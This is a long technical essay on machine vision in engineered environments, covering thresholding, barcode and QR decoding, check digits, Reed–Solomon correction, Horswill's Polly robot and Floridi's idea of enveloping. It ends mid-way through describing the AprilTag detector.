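# Engineered environments where hand-defined machine vision works reliably

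## Hand-written rules, learned classifiers and engineered environments

Machine vision uses cameras and software to find, identify or measure things without a person looking at the picture. Factories use it to inspect parts, shops and hospitals use it to read barcodes, and carmakers use it to keep cars between painted lines. A camera produces only a grid of brightness values, so every system needs a criterion that turns the grid into a statement about the world, such as "here is a part", "this is parcel 4071" or "the lane edge is 40 centimetres to the left". A hand-defined rule is a criterion that people wrote down explicitly, as a threshold, a geometric test or a code check, while a learned classifier is one that a program fitted to examples and stores in numerical parameters.

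Hand-defined rules are usually short enough to read and check, but they give correct answers only when the scene meets certain conditions. People often create those conditions by adding a lamp, a fence or a printed pattern. A place altered or restricted for this purpose is an engineered environment, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the practice enveloping.

### A dark part on a bright belt

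One simple setup places a camera above a translucent conveyor belt and a lamp underneath. Quality Magazine's *Gain control on lighting* recommends this arrangement, called backlighting, wherever possible, because opaque objects then appear dark against a bright field. Grey values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the belt comes out near 200 and a metal part near 30, a one-line rule can separate them: every pixel below 120 belongs to a part, and every other pixel belongs to the belt. Any threshold between 30 and 200 would work equally well, so slight dimming as the lamp ages does no harm.

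The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Thresholding* applies the same rule to a real picture of a dark object on a lighter background. The histogram, which counts how many pixels have each grey value, has two separate peaks, and a threshold of 120 divides them.

The rule can fail when daylight from a window replaces the lamp. The grey value of a spot in the image is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the share that its surface reflects. Suppose the belt reflects 80% and the part 20%. In sunlight that would give a perfectly white surface a grey value of 250, the belt comes out at 200 and the part at 50, so the threshold of 120 still works. If a shadow then cuts the light on one stretch of belt to a fifth, that stretch comes out at 40 and the rule reports a part where there is none, which is a false positive. Lowering the threshold does not help, because it would have to be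 no higher than 40 to exclude the shadowed belt and above 50 to detect a part in the sun. With these two surfaces, a single threshold can work only while the strongest light in the scene is less than four times the weakest.

The Edinburgh page also shows this failure in an image of a square under a lighting gradient (Fisher, Perkins and colleagues, 2003, *Square with hole*). The two peaks in the image's histogram have merged, and thresholds of 80 and 120 both give bad results. According to the textbook chapter *Regions*, designers usually cannot compute a threshold in advance, because the geometry of the lighting controls how the grey values spread.

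The usual fix is to choose a separate threshold for each neighbourhood of the image. The University of Edinburgh's *Adaptive Thresholding* recommends this for shadows and gradients, and it gives reasonable results on the square. The method still assumes nearly even light, but only within each neighbourhood, which must be large enough to include some part and some belt. Fisher and colleagues tried windows of 7 by 7 and 140 by 140 pixels. The right size for a given production line depends on the size of the parts.

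An environment assumption is a statement about the world that must hold for a rule to be right or a proof to apply. The backlit belt satisfied at least these:

- the belt is bright everywhere in the camera's view;
- the part is opaque, and its outline is all that matters;
- no other light is strong enough to change the picture;
- camera position and exposure stay fixed;
- nothing else that is dark crosses the view.

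None of these conditions appears in the program. According to Vision Doctor's *Backlight illumination*, the lamp's excess brightness makes the station relatively immune to stray light from other sources. Other conditions, such as uneven backlighting and scattered light, need to be measured. EMVA's *Machine Vision*, from the European trade association for the field, shows an image of a commercial backlight whose grey values ranged from 59 to 93. Edmund Optics' *Silhouetting illumination in machine vision* shows light scattering off a shiny metal object and smearing its edge over about 30 pixels.

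The last assumption on the list is the easiest to overlook. The rule finds dark regions, so it would also detect a dark glove dropped on the belt. It can be used to find parts only because the factory keeps such objects off the belt.

### What a learned classifier changes

The factory could instead collect thousands of pictures of the belt in sun and shadow, have people label the parts, and use a training program to adjust a classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The classifier would probably work in shadows like those in the pictures, and it might learn to ignore gloves if some of the pictures included them.

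The drawback of a learned classifier is that nobody can tell from its program the conditions under which it will work. Those conditions are defined relative to the training data. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call the typical one "no distribution shift", meaning that what the system observes in operation must follow the same statistical distribution as its training and calibration data. Tests can detect a violation, but a technician cannot check the condition with an instrument such as a light meter.

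Learned classifiers also depend on weather and light. In a simulated drive described in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), heavy daytime rain and a partly hidden object badly reduced the perception system's confidence and delayed it too long for safe driving. Both approaches therefore make assumptions about the environment, but they differ in whether people can write those assumptions down and check a site against them.

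### Why "pedestrian" resists a rule and "valid barcode" does not

A specification states precisely what a system must do, so that people can check or prove that the system does it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines a specification by a precondition and a postcondition. For every input that meets the precondition, the input and the program's output together must meet the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one correct output for each permitted input, while a partial one may allow several.

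*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition is clear enough for a court to use, but a program that receives pixels cannot apply it, because being a person is not a property of pixels.

Salay and Czarnecki try to write better rules for recognising a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian. But this rule misses a pedestrian who is in a wheelchair, has an arm missing and has their head hidden behind another object. A pedestrian is also less than 8 feet tall, but so is a litter bin, so height alone isn't enough. Adding more conditions doesn't solve what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. "Leg", "torso" and "head" have no complete definition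 in terms of pixels either, so the rule explains one undefined word with several others.

Engineers sometimes replace a concept such as "pedestrian" with something measurable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of requiring that any box the system draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in each dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. This requirement is precise and useful for testing, but it presupposes that someone already knows where the pedestrian is. It doesn't define how to recognise one, so a human labeller has to do that.

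A valid barcode is ultimately defined by widths and reflectances, which an instrument can measure. ISO/IEC's *EAN/UPC bar code symbology specification* (2025), the international standard for the codes on retail goods, sets out the patterns, the dimensions and their tolerances, the blank margin around the symbol and a reference algorithm for decoding it. Each digit is a pattern of two bars and two spaces, seven units wide, according to iTeh Standards' *EAN/UPC bar code symbology specification*, and every symbol carries a check digit. Manufacturers build readers to meet the published definition, so no one has to work out from examples what a barcode is. Pedestrians, by contrast, existed before anyone defined them and can't be changed to fit a definition.

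The standard defines a valid symbol, but it cannot guarantee that a particular camera will get a good enough picture of one. That again depends on assumptions about the environment, in this case about light, focus and undamaged print.

Safety-critical software is harder to check without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a set of training examples cannot replace one, because the set is finite and perhaps unrepresentative, whereas a specification covers every permitted input. They reviewed the methods that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, recommends for checking software. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods cannot be used, even when engineers can understand the program's inner workings.

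Researchers are still looking for substitutes. One is the "perception contract" in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), which assigns to each true state of a system the set of outputs that its perception module might give. An engineer can reason with such a set, but the paper has to use data to settle whether the real module's outputs stay inside it. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

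### Misreads and no-reads

A barcode reader can fail in two ways. In a no-read, it reports no value although a code is present. *Detailed No Read Message*, from Microscan's documentation, shows that readers can give a reason for the failure, such as not finding the finder pattern (the part of the symbol used to locate it). In a misread, the reader reports a wrong value as if it were right. A device manual on ManualsOnline says the decoding program's own checks do not detect the error. A misread therefore looks the same as a successful read to the user and in the log.

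Some hospital wristband printers at Emory University had faulty heating elements that left white streaks parallel to the bars, changing the bars' widths and the patient number they encoded. In *Patient Misidentifications Caused by Errors in Standard Bar Code Technology*, Snyder, Carter and colleagues (2010) removed misread wristbands from use and rescanned them with five scanner models. A single barcode produced as many as three wrong patient identifiers, and the code's internal integrity check did not catch them. Fantz, a co-author, and Charles Hawker, who wrote an editorial on the study, discussed the results in a podcast of the same title. One brand of reader had signalled errors and substituted no numbers, while others substituted many. Hawker put the observed error rate at about one in 84,000, compared with the one in 2.8 million to one in 37 million that the laboratory field expected.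 The hospital caught the mistakes before they harmed anyone.

A single failure rate that combined no-reads and misreads would hide the difference between them. Suppose two readers each fail once in a thousand scans. If one reader's failures are all no-reads, a nurse scans again, but if the other's are all misreads, one result in a thousand may go into a stranger's medical record. Worse, a designer can improve the combined rate by making the reader accept more damaged codes, which turns most of the former no-reads into correct reads but a few into misreads.

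A no-read is safe only if what happens next is safe. A nurse can scan again, and a warehouse vehicle can stop when it loses its markers. But a vehicle that stops only when it detects a marker will keep moving if the reader misses it.

### Own position, marked objects and unmarked objects

How far printed patterns can help depends on what a system has to perceive, and there are three cases.

When a vehicle or robot needs to determine its position, people can put marks at known places. These may be lines on a road or fiducial markers, which are printed patterns designed for a camera to find, identify and use to measure position and orientation. Olson's *AprilTag* describes a widely used kind, a black-and-white square. A program can calculate the camera's position and orientation relative to the square from a single image, given only the camera's focal length and the square's printed size. This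 approach assumes that the markers are clean, in view and where the map shows them, which the site's owner controls.

A system may also need to identify objects that carry markers, such as parcels or patients with wristbands. This works only if the right marker is on the right object. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, a study of barcode scanning at a British demonstrator site, lists among the risks that staff assume an incorrect wristband is correct and a patient gets the wrong treatment. Checking the code can't detect this error because the scanner has read it correctly.

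Some objects carry no marker, such as a child, a deer or a box that fell off a lorry. Reading markers more reliably does not help detect them, and an image with no markers does not show that the way is clear. A site's owner can try to keep such objects out, for example with a fence, but their absence then becomes one more assumption about the environment. Alternatively, the system can distinguish only between objects and non-objects. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that this may be enough for avoiding obstacles, and that this stronger safety requirement may be completely specifiable even though "pedestrian" is not. However, such a system would also brake for harmless objects, such as a drifting plastic bag.

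### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis can cover cases too rare to test, but its results are only as accurate as the model behind them. Olson calculated how often a stray pattern would pass for a valid marker if such patterns were random, then ran the detector's coding scheme on 180,829 photographs containing no markers. Simple shapes were more common in real scenes than the random model assumed, so the observed false-positive rate fell below the calculated one only after Olson excluded the simplest codes.

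A proof covers every case that its model admits. Li and colleagues explain that a property proved for the model also holds for the actual system if the assumptions connecting the model to the site are true. The proof does not establish those assumptions, so *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats validating a guarantee in its deployment setting as a separate task. Authors often say little about this step. In the 104 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, safety was the most common guarantee, but sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the assumptions by category.

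Laboratory tests can isolate the cause of a failure. The Emory team, for example, printed pristine copies of the faulty barcodes for comparison. Such tests do not measure how often that cause occurs outside the laboratory, and they are poor at revealing rare failures. If a reader misreads once in 84,000 scans, a test of 1,000 scans will most likely produce no misreads, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes roughly 250,000 scans. Field measurements, such as those from a camera driven along public roads, include real wear and weather, but only on the chosen roads and days.

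Operating records cover far more cases than tests do. A warehouse may log millions of scans a year. But those results depend on the whole arrangement, including fences and attentive staff, so it is hard to tell how much of the reliability comes from the vision rule itself. Misreads are also logged as successes unless someone compares them with an independent source. A good incident report proves that a failure can happen and may trace how it happened, down to a heating element in a printer. But incident reports don't provide a failure rate, because they don't count the occasions when nothing went wrong and they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

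## Theoretical arguments for fitting the world to the machine

Backlit belts and printed barcodes solve particular problems. Some philosophers and roboticists have argued more generally that people should choose or change a machine's surroundings instead of relying on it to cope with any surroundings.

### Enveloping

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extends the word to mean shaping a space so that a machine with limited abilities succeeds in it. A dishwasher's built-in envelope is a closed box with racks that hold everything in place, so spraying hot water is enough and the machine doesn't need to tell a plate from a cup. Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, makes the same point about industrial robots. Manufacturers build artificial environments around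 them rather than sending them out into the world to build cars.

Enveloping was once confined to the inside of a machine or a factory. Floridi argues that it has since spread everywhere, and that driverless vehicles were improving in 2011 because their surroundings suited them better, not because anyone had produced real machine intelligence. He offers no measurements for this. Separating the two causes would require running the same vehicle on adapted and unadapted roads. The dishwasher example supports only the narrower claim that enveloping can be enough for a simple machine to succeed. Enveloping may not be necessary, since a learned classifier may cope with an unadapted environment.

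A Syndicate symposium on Floridi's 2023 book sets out a later version of the argument. Floridi distinguishes difficult tasks, which take skill, from complex tasks, which take many steps. Enveloping makes a task less difficult but often more complex, and computers handle complexity well. He also contrasts chess, whose moves exist only because its rules generate them, with football, whose rules only restrict what people do with a ball they could kick anyway. By this distinction, a barcode is like chess because its standard creates the pattern that the scanner has to recognise, while a pedestrian, who exists without any such standard, is like football.

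Floridi also sees a danger in enveloping. In *Enveloping the World*, he asks whether technologies will empower people or force them to adjust because that is the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work. A dishwasher requires only a small adjustment, such as buying dishwasher-safe plates. Floridi wants people to foresee what a technology will demand of them, rather than stop enveloping altogether. They could then reject the worst distortions and knowingly put up with others, for example while they wait for a better design.

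### What people must know about a machine

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turns Floridi's explanation of why machines succeed into a condition for using them responsibly. He accepts programs whose reasoning nobody can follow, provided that people know enough about them to keep them where they can do no harm. They need to know five things:

- the training data, because a skin-cancer classifier trained mostly on pictures of fair skin does poorly on dark skin;
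- the inputs, meaning the combined data from all the sensors;
- the function, without which nobody can test how well the machine performs it;
- the outputs, meaning everything the machine can do, including harm;
- the boundaries, meaning the situations in which it will work, such as one floor of a home for a robot vacuum cleaner.

Strict limits on a machine's outputs or surroundings can make up for not knowing its inputs. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can output only legal moves, so it would be harmless even if someone connected it to street cameras all over the world. If nobody knows the inputs of a machine with rotating blades and swinging hammers, it is acceptable only in something like a protected arena. A driverless car is the hard case because its possible inputs are unlimited and its outputs can kill people.

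Robbins says a fully enveloped road would have to exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Its signs and lines would emit signals, and the cars could not leave it. A car would then no longer miss a stop sign because of mud or fog. Engineers were already arguing in 1997 over whether to equip roads or cars. Robbins adds that an envelope can itself be unethical. If the money goes into roads for driverless cars, for instance, people who cannot afford such cars are left with crumbling roads. He concludes that using the machine is unethical if the envelope is too hard to build.

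Robbins's argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Elon Musk has objected that opposing autonomous cars leads to deaths. Robbins replies that enveloped machines leave plenty of room for innovation, but this doesn't settle whether an unenveloped car would be acceptable if it killed fewer people than human drivers do. He says it would be next to impossible to show that a hospital robot that decides which patients to treat first does less harm than people. The comparison is easier for cars, since people can count crashes per kilometre.

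People can understand a hand-defined rule without examining training data, since they can read the criterion itself. The limits on where the rule works are less clear. An owner cannot tell from "one floor of a home" which floors are suitable without an analysis of the rule.

### How a constraint on the habitat replaces a computation

Polly was a robot that used a black-and-white camera to guide visitors around the seventh floor of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. In *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* (1995), its builder, Ian Horswill, derives Polly's rule for avoiding obstacles, which takes little computation, from a more general method and states the condition that permits each step.

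The robot has to turn towards the side with more free floor. Stereo vision is a general way to find that side. A program matches edges between the pictures from two cameras, measures how far each edge shifts and calculates its position in space. It then projects the edges onto the floor, and the parts of the floor where none land are free.

This method is slow, and it works poorly on the laboratory's carpet, which looked blank from a distance and so offered no edges to match. A designer can make the program treat blank regions as flat, but then it no longer measures the floor there. If the robot stood above a cliff of blank material, the program would fill in a flat surface across the drop. So the general method also depends on an assumption about its environment. Horswill derives Polly's rule from the general method in three steps.

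He first drops the need for exact distances. Steering only requires comparing the distance on the left with the distance on the right, so any number that always grows with distance is enough. This step depends on the task and assumes nothing about the building.

Horswill next replaces distance with height in the picture, which requires what he calls the ground-plane constraint. The floor must be flat, and every object must stand on it without overhanging the area where it touches. A pyramid meets this condition when it rests on its base but not when it is balanced on its point. For a level camera at height *h* with focal length *f*, a point on the floor at distance *n* appears *fh/n* below the centre of the picture. As *n* grows, *fh/n* shrinks, so more distant floor appears higher up. He proves that this also holds for a camera tilted downward.

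The same formula gives the wrong distance when the constraint fails. If a bar hangs one metre ahead at half the camera's height, it appears *fh*/2 below the image centre, where the floor two metres away would appear. The robot then estimates twice as much free space as it has.

The last step replaces recognising obstacles with detecting texture. It requires the background-texture constraint, under which the light is even, objects have coarse surface markings and the carpet has only fine ones or none. Let *ω* be the spatial frequency below which the carpet has no pattern. Moving away from a surface, or viewing it at a slant, can only make its pattern look finer. So if no surface is closer than *d* focal lengths, a filter that responds only to frequencies below *dω* will respond to objects and never to carpet. Any linear filter in that range works, so the choice of edge detector does not matter.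 The filter also responds to the outlines of plain objects if they differ from the carpet in brightness and are fully in view.

The remaining program is very short. It starts at the bottom of each column of the picture, moves up until it meets an edge, and records the height. The robot then turns towards the side where the heights are greater. Horswill (1994) reports in *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* that the robot processed pictures of 64 by 48 pixels about 15 times a second.

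Horswill calls the set of environments in which a system works its habitat, *H*. If *g* is the general system, *s* the cheap one and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ the constraints used along the way, then

*H*ₛ ⊇ *H*_g ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ.

The simpler system works wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold. It may also work elsewhere, because the constraints are sufficient but not always necessary. Designers can also use the derivation to work out what to change for a new site. In a building with patterned carpet, only the texture step fails, so the designer can substitute a colour detector and keep the rest.

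The derivation rests on assumed constraints, so it cannot prove that a particular corridor meets them. Horswill calls these constraints partial theories of the environment, which people must test.

### Finding regularities and making them

*Polly* (Horswill, 1993) presents its robot as evidence that simple vision can do real tasks in unmodified places. But the robot used the flat floors, plain carpet and steady lighting that builders had already provided for the people who worked in the offices.

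Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, point out that an agent that stays in one place can create and maintain regularities instead of just finding them. For example, a cook who always returns the knives to the same drawer doesn't have to search for one. Hammond (1990) had sorted such regularities into classes, with strategies for increasing each, in *Learning and Enforcement*. Hammond, Converse and Grass returned to the subject in *The stabilization of environments* (1995).

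Safety depends partly on whether someone maintains the regularity that a vision system relies on. A site owner can commit in writing to keeping a floor plain and be held accountable for it, but nobody at MIT had committed to preserving the corridors where Polly ran.

Polly's basic navigation ran for hundreds of hours, and Horswill changed no parameters for other floors of the building. Navigation failed on the ninth floor and in the basement, where shiny tiles reflected the ceiling lights and the reflections counted as obstacles. In dim corridors at Brown University, the edge detector often missed the line between carpet and wall, and the robot sometimes drove into walls. Horswill never tested it at a downward staircase, which breaks the ground-plane constraint, because he was "not brave enough". He describes much of this evidence as anecdotal, and it includes no failure rate.

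### The regress objection

A rule is reliable only while its assumptions hold, so something has to detect when they fail. If a second camera program does this, its own assumptions must be monitored too. The chain may end in a question such as "is anything unusual in view?", for which nobody can write a rule. In that case, enveloping has only moved the perception task that nobody can define from the main program to its monitor.

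Polly had such a monitor. The border between two carpets looked like an obstacle, so Horswill added a rule to recognise borders. If a small window at the bottom centre of the picture contained a horizontal edge of medium contrast and no pixel brighter than 120, the robot ignored horizontal edges until it had passed the border. This rule worked only if borders ran across the robot's path. On some floors they ran parallel to the walls, and the robot stayed in the strip between border and wall. The rule also worked only if nothing else looked like a border. A dark grey plank lying across the corridor could pass the same test, and the robot would then ignore its edge.

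The force of the objection depends on the assumption. A light meter can check that a corridor is bright enough, and a spirit level can check the camera's tilt. The chain of checks ends with these instruments because each measures a quantity and people can test it against a known reference. No instrument can check that nothing in the corridor will match the carpet's brightness, because that assumption covers every object that might ever turn up. The objection holds for such assumptions unless the designer can remove the need to recognise when they fail.

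### Checks that fail safe

One way to avoid the regress is to let the machine move only on positive evidence that the way is clear, and stop otherwise. Polly's program counted every pixel darker than 40 grey levels as an obstacle, because its edge detector was unreliable in the dark, so nobody had to define what might be standing there. This ends the regress for darkness, provided that stopping is safe.

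The drawback is that Polly sometimes stops when nothing is in its way. Shafts of morning sun from office doors halted it, and it once grazed a doorway while trying to get around the light. Under newly fitted, dimmer ceiling lights, one shadow was dark enough to make the robot swerve. Horswill first corrected this by placing an obstacle opposite the shadow. Lowering the darkness threshold also worked, but the robot then no longer stopped for dark obstacles in dark areas.

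A fail-safe check also works only if the failure is visible in the image. Some objects in the laboratory reflected as much light as the carpet they stood on, so they looked like clear floor to Polly's camera. Polly could therefore drive toward them. The check assumes that no obstacle looks like clear floor. Printed markers do not remove this assumption, because a marker can be readable even when the path is blocked.

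A bump switch avoids the problem, because anything solid that presses it counts as an obstacle, whatever it looks like. Horswill found such switches extremely useful, but of little or no use at high speed. A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a bumper that sticks out 10 centimetres, has to brake at about half the acceleration of gravity to stop in time. At 10 metres per second, it would have to brake a hundred times as hard.

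### Physical exclusion

A wall makes an assumption true, so nothing has to check it. A dishwasher's door keeps hands out, so the machine doesn't need to recognise them. Robbins gives a more extreme case, a machine that can fire bullets, which may be acceptable if it fires only on a user's command and stays inside a bulletproof room. Exclusion avoids the regress completely for anything the wall can stop, as long as the wall stays intact and closed. A simple switch can detect an open gate but not a person who was already inside when the gate closed, so someone has to look inside first.

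People lose some use of a space when it is fitted to a machine. Horswill kept sunlight off Polly's carpet by having office doors closed, but people worked in those offices. He logged one test in which the door of room 711 opened at 9:07, sunlight swamped the camera and he had to disable the robot's motors. He restarted it at 9:09, after the occupant had left and shut the door. On Robbins's enveloped road, the losses include walking and cycling, which is the kind of adjustment that worries Floridi.

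### Scheduled inspection

Robbins gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner can look over the floor before switching it on. The owner recognises a stray cable or sock without needing a definition of either. The system still relies on undefined perception, but a person now does the perceiving, without hurry and before the machine moves. This frees the machine, but not the whole system, from the regress. A proof about the machine can assume a clear floor, but the owner has to judge whether it is clear. The inspection has a specification too only when inspectors measure something against a written limit, such as the light level in a corridor.

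Inspection takes labour, and failures can go unnoticed between visits. If an assumption fails at a random moment, the failure goes undetected for half the interval between inspections on average. With weekly checks, a lamp that fails once a year goes undetected for about three and a half days, or 1% of the year. That may be tolerable for lamps and worn paint, which staff can also replace early. But an office door can open a minute after the inspector has left, and a child can run onto a road at any time. No practical inspection schedule is frequent enough for such cases, so they need either a barrier or a detector that responds to anything solid.

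## The mathematics of barcodes and fiducial markers

The designer of a machine-readable pattern can choose one that the machine is unlikely to confuse with other patterns or the background, and can calculate how unlikely. These calculations apply only after a camera has turned the scene into widths or bits, so they do not cover fog, glare or a dirty lens.

### Reading bars by their relative widths

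GS1 (2024), the organisation that manages retail product numbers, publishes a reference algorithm for decoding the barcodes on groceries. UPC-A, the American version of these barcodes, holds 12 digits and is 95 modules wide, where a module is the width of the narrowest bar. It starts with a three-module guard pattern, followed by six digits of seven modules each, a five-module centre guard, six more digits and a final three-module guard. Each side needs a blank margin of at least nine modules.

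A module's width in pixels depends on how far away the label is, so the algorithm compares widths within each digit. Suppose a camera measures a digit in the left half as a space of 3.2 pixels, a bar of 12.3, a space of 2.7 and a bar of 3.0, for a total width *S* of 21.2 pixels. The right edges of the two bars are 2.7 + 3.0 = 5.7 pixels apart, and the left edges are 12.3 + 2.7 = 15.0 pixels apart. Multiplying each distance by 7/*S* gives 1.88 and 4.95 modules, which round to 2 and 5. The standard's table assigns that pair to the digit 3. If the label moves twice as far away, every width halves and the result stays the same. If either distance rounds to less than 2 or more than 5 modules, the algorithm rejects the digit, which produces a no-read.

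The algorithm measures between matching edges to avoid errors from ink spread. If the ink widens every bar by the same small amount, each left edge moves left and each right edge moves right, but the distance from one right edge to the next does not change.

Four pairs of distances are ambiguous, however. In the left half of the label, GS1's *Data carriers* defines a 1 as widths of 2, 2, 2 and 1 modules and a 7 as widths of 1, 3, 1 and 2, both starting with a space. Both digits give distances of 3 and 4. The digits 2 and 8 form a similar pair. To tell a 1 from a 7, the algorithm adds the widths of the two bars, which total three modules for a 1 and five for a 7, and uses four as the dividing line. This sum does change when ink spreads. If each bar grows by more than half a module, about 0.17 millimetres at a common label size, the sum for a printed 1 passes four and the scanner reads a 7.

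The code does catch a simpler kind of damage, in which a single edge inside a digit shifts by one module. The bars of each digit total an odd number of modules in the left half of a UPC-A label and an even number in the right half. The shift changes the total from odd to even or back, so the digit no longer fits its half. But when a 1 turns into a 7, both bars grow by one module, so the total stays odd. The patent *Bar code decoding using moving averages to break the (N.K.) code barrier* (Frank, Storch and van Haagen, 1999) treats these substitutions as a known problem and describes a decoder meant to eliminate them. GS1 requires only that scanners read symbols that meet its specifications, so two models may handle the same bad label differently.

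### The check digit

The last digit of a UPC-A number is calculated from the other eleven. For 03600029145, the calculation is:

1. Add the digits in odd positions: 0 + 6 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 14.
2. Multiply by three: 42.
3. Add the digits in even positions: 3 + 0 + 0 + 9 + 4 = 16, for a total of 58.
4. Choose the digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten: 2.

The label therefore carries 036000291452. GS1's *AIDC validation rules* use the check digit to verify that a scanner has read and decoded the bars correctly.

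The check catches any single wrong digit. Changing a digit by 1 to 9 changes the total by that amount or three times it, and neither is ever a multiple of ten. The check also catches most swaps of neighbouring digits, but misses those whose digits differ by five, such as 1 and 6. If damage scrambles several digits at random, about one wrong number in ten passes.

Ink spread affects the whole label at once, so the damage is not random. Thicker bars turn a 1 into a 7 in the left half of the label and a 7 into a 1 in the right half, where the bar widths are arranged differently. If the valid number 013000070003 is printed with bars more than half a module too wide, the reference algorithm reads 073000010003. The 1 and the 7 have swapped places, but both are in even positions, so the total is the same and the check digit still fits. The one-in-ten estimate does not apply here, because the two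 errors have the same cause and cancel out.

### Reed–Solomon correction

A check digit can detect an error but not correct it. Data Matrix and QR codes, which store data in a grid of dark and light cells, include enough extra data to correct errors. Both use Reed–Solomon codes, which Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon introduced in 1960.

For example, a label can encode the numbers 3 and 2 as the line *y* = 3 + 2*x* by printing the line's heights at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 5, 7 and 9. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, so 11 counts as 0 and 12 as 1. Two different lines can share at most one of the four heights, so any two valid labels differ in at least three places. If dirt changes the 7 to a 4, the scanner reads 3, 5, 4, 9. Only the original line passes through three of these four points, so the scanner can restore the 7.

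Suppose that damage changes two heights and the reader receives 3, 6, 9, 9. No line passes through all four points, so a reader that only checks for errors reports a no-read. A reader that repairs one error finds that the first three points lie on *y* = 3 + 3*x*, changes the last 9 to a 1 and misreads the message as 3 and 3.

Repairing errors raises this risk. Of the 11⁴ = 14,641 possible sets of four heights, 121 are valid, or 0.8%. Each valid set has 40 others that differ from it in one place. A reader that repairs one error accepts those too, so it accepts 121 × 41 = 4,961 sets, or 34% of all possible sets.

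QR codes apply the same principle to bytes (groups of eight bits), with curves of higher degree in place of lines. Mateer's slides on damaged QR codes use a code of 26 bytes, 13 of which carry the message. Any two valid strings differ in at least 14 bytes, so a reader can repair up to six wrong bytes. The probability that a random 26-byte string is valid is about 5 × 10⁻³². With repairs of up to six bytes, the probability that the reader accepts a random string rises to about 3 × 10⁻¹².

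The margin against misreads is smaller when a code has fewer check bytes. With 19 message bytes and 7 check bytes, a reader could repair three errors, but it would then accept about six random strings in ten million. If it repairs only two, it accepts about three in ten billion. The device manual on ManualsOnline describes reserving some of the extra characters for detecting errors, so that a badly damaged symbol is not decoded as wrong data.

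Whoever prints a QR code chooses one of four error correction levels, which allow a reader to restore about 7%, 15%, 25% or 30% of the bytes if the symbol is damaged, according to Seagull Scientific's *Error Correction (QR Code)*. A higher level makes the symbol more complex and possibly harder to print accurately, according to GS1 UK's *Error correction levels*.

Correcting errors by byte helps with scratches and stains, because they damage neighbouring cells. Nine wrong bits in a row affect at most two bytes, so they use no more of the code's capacity than two wrong bits in different bytes. A reader can also repair more bytes if the positions of the bad ones are known, for example because a logo covers them. Mateer asks how a decoder could use this information. Repairing a byte at a known position takes one check byte instead of two, so 13 check bytes could restore 13 hidden bytes, but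 none would be left to detect other errors. Any values in the other 13 bytes would produce a message, so a single error among them would go undetected and cause a misread.

### ARToolKit and ARTag

Product codes hold a lot of data, and a person or a machine usually presents them to the scanner at close range. A robot may have to find a fiducial marker in the corner of a cluttered image and use it to work out its own position, so these markers carry few bits in large cells.

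ARToolKit, an early marker system built for augmented reality, used a black square with a picture inside, such as the letter A. The program applied one brightness threshold, set by the user, to the whole image, searched for black squares and compared the contents of each with stored pictures. According to Olson, the threshold fails when the light changes, covering even a modest part of the border usually prevents detection, each additional picture requires another slow comparison, and it is hard to draw many pictures that all look sufficiently different.

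Fiala (2005), in *ARTag, a Fiducial Marker System Using Digital Techniques*, replaced the picture inside each marker with a grid of black and white cells that encodes a number, with a checksum and error correction. ARTag offered 2,002 numbers and found its squares by linking edges, without a brightness threshold. Designers could count how many bits differed between two markers rather than judge whether two drawings looked alike. But Fiala did not publish the details of the detector, and Olson wrote AprilTag partly to provide an open and fully documented system.

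### How the 2011 AprilTag detector works

The first AprilTag detector begins by blurring the image slightly to reduce noise. It then computes the gradient at every pixel, which is the direction in which brightness rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The gradients along a straight side of a tag all point the same way.

Next, the program groups neighbouring pixels into edges. It starts with each pixel as its own group and considers merging neighbours in order of how similar their gradient directions are. Let *D* be the spread of directions within a group. The program merges groups *n* and *m* only if

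*D*(*n* ∪ *m*) ≤ min(*D*(*n*), *D*(*m*)) + *K*/|*n* ∪ *m*|,

where |*n* ∪ *m*| is the number of pixels in the merged group. A second test of the same form applies to steepness. The last term gives small groups some freedom to vary, which shrinks as they grow, so a long edge cannot gradually bend round a corner. Olson set *K* to 100 for direction and 1,200 for steepness, and found that a broad range of values worked.

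The program fits a straight line segment to each group of pixels, giving the most weight to those where brightness changes most steeply, and orients the segment so that its dark side is on the left. It then searches for chains of four segments that turn counter-clockwise around a dark interior. Each segment has to begin near the end of the previous one, within twice the segment's length plus five pixels. This generous limit allows the program to find a tag even when something covers part of its border, but it also lets through many four-sided shapes that are not tags. In Olson's sample image, which contains two tags, the program found four candidates. One of the extra shapes combined three sides of a tag with the edge of the paper, and the other surrounded a single cell inside a tag.

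The corners of a candidate are the points where its four fitted lines cross. Because each line rests on many pixels, the corners are accurate to a small fraction of a pixel. From them the program calculates a homography, a formula that converts any position (*X*, *Y*) on a flat tag to a position (*x*, *y*) in the image:

*x* = (*h*₁*X* + *h*₂*Y* + *h*₃) / (*h*₇*X* + *h*₈*Y* + *h*₉)

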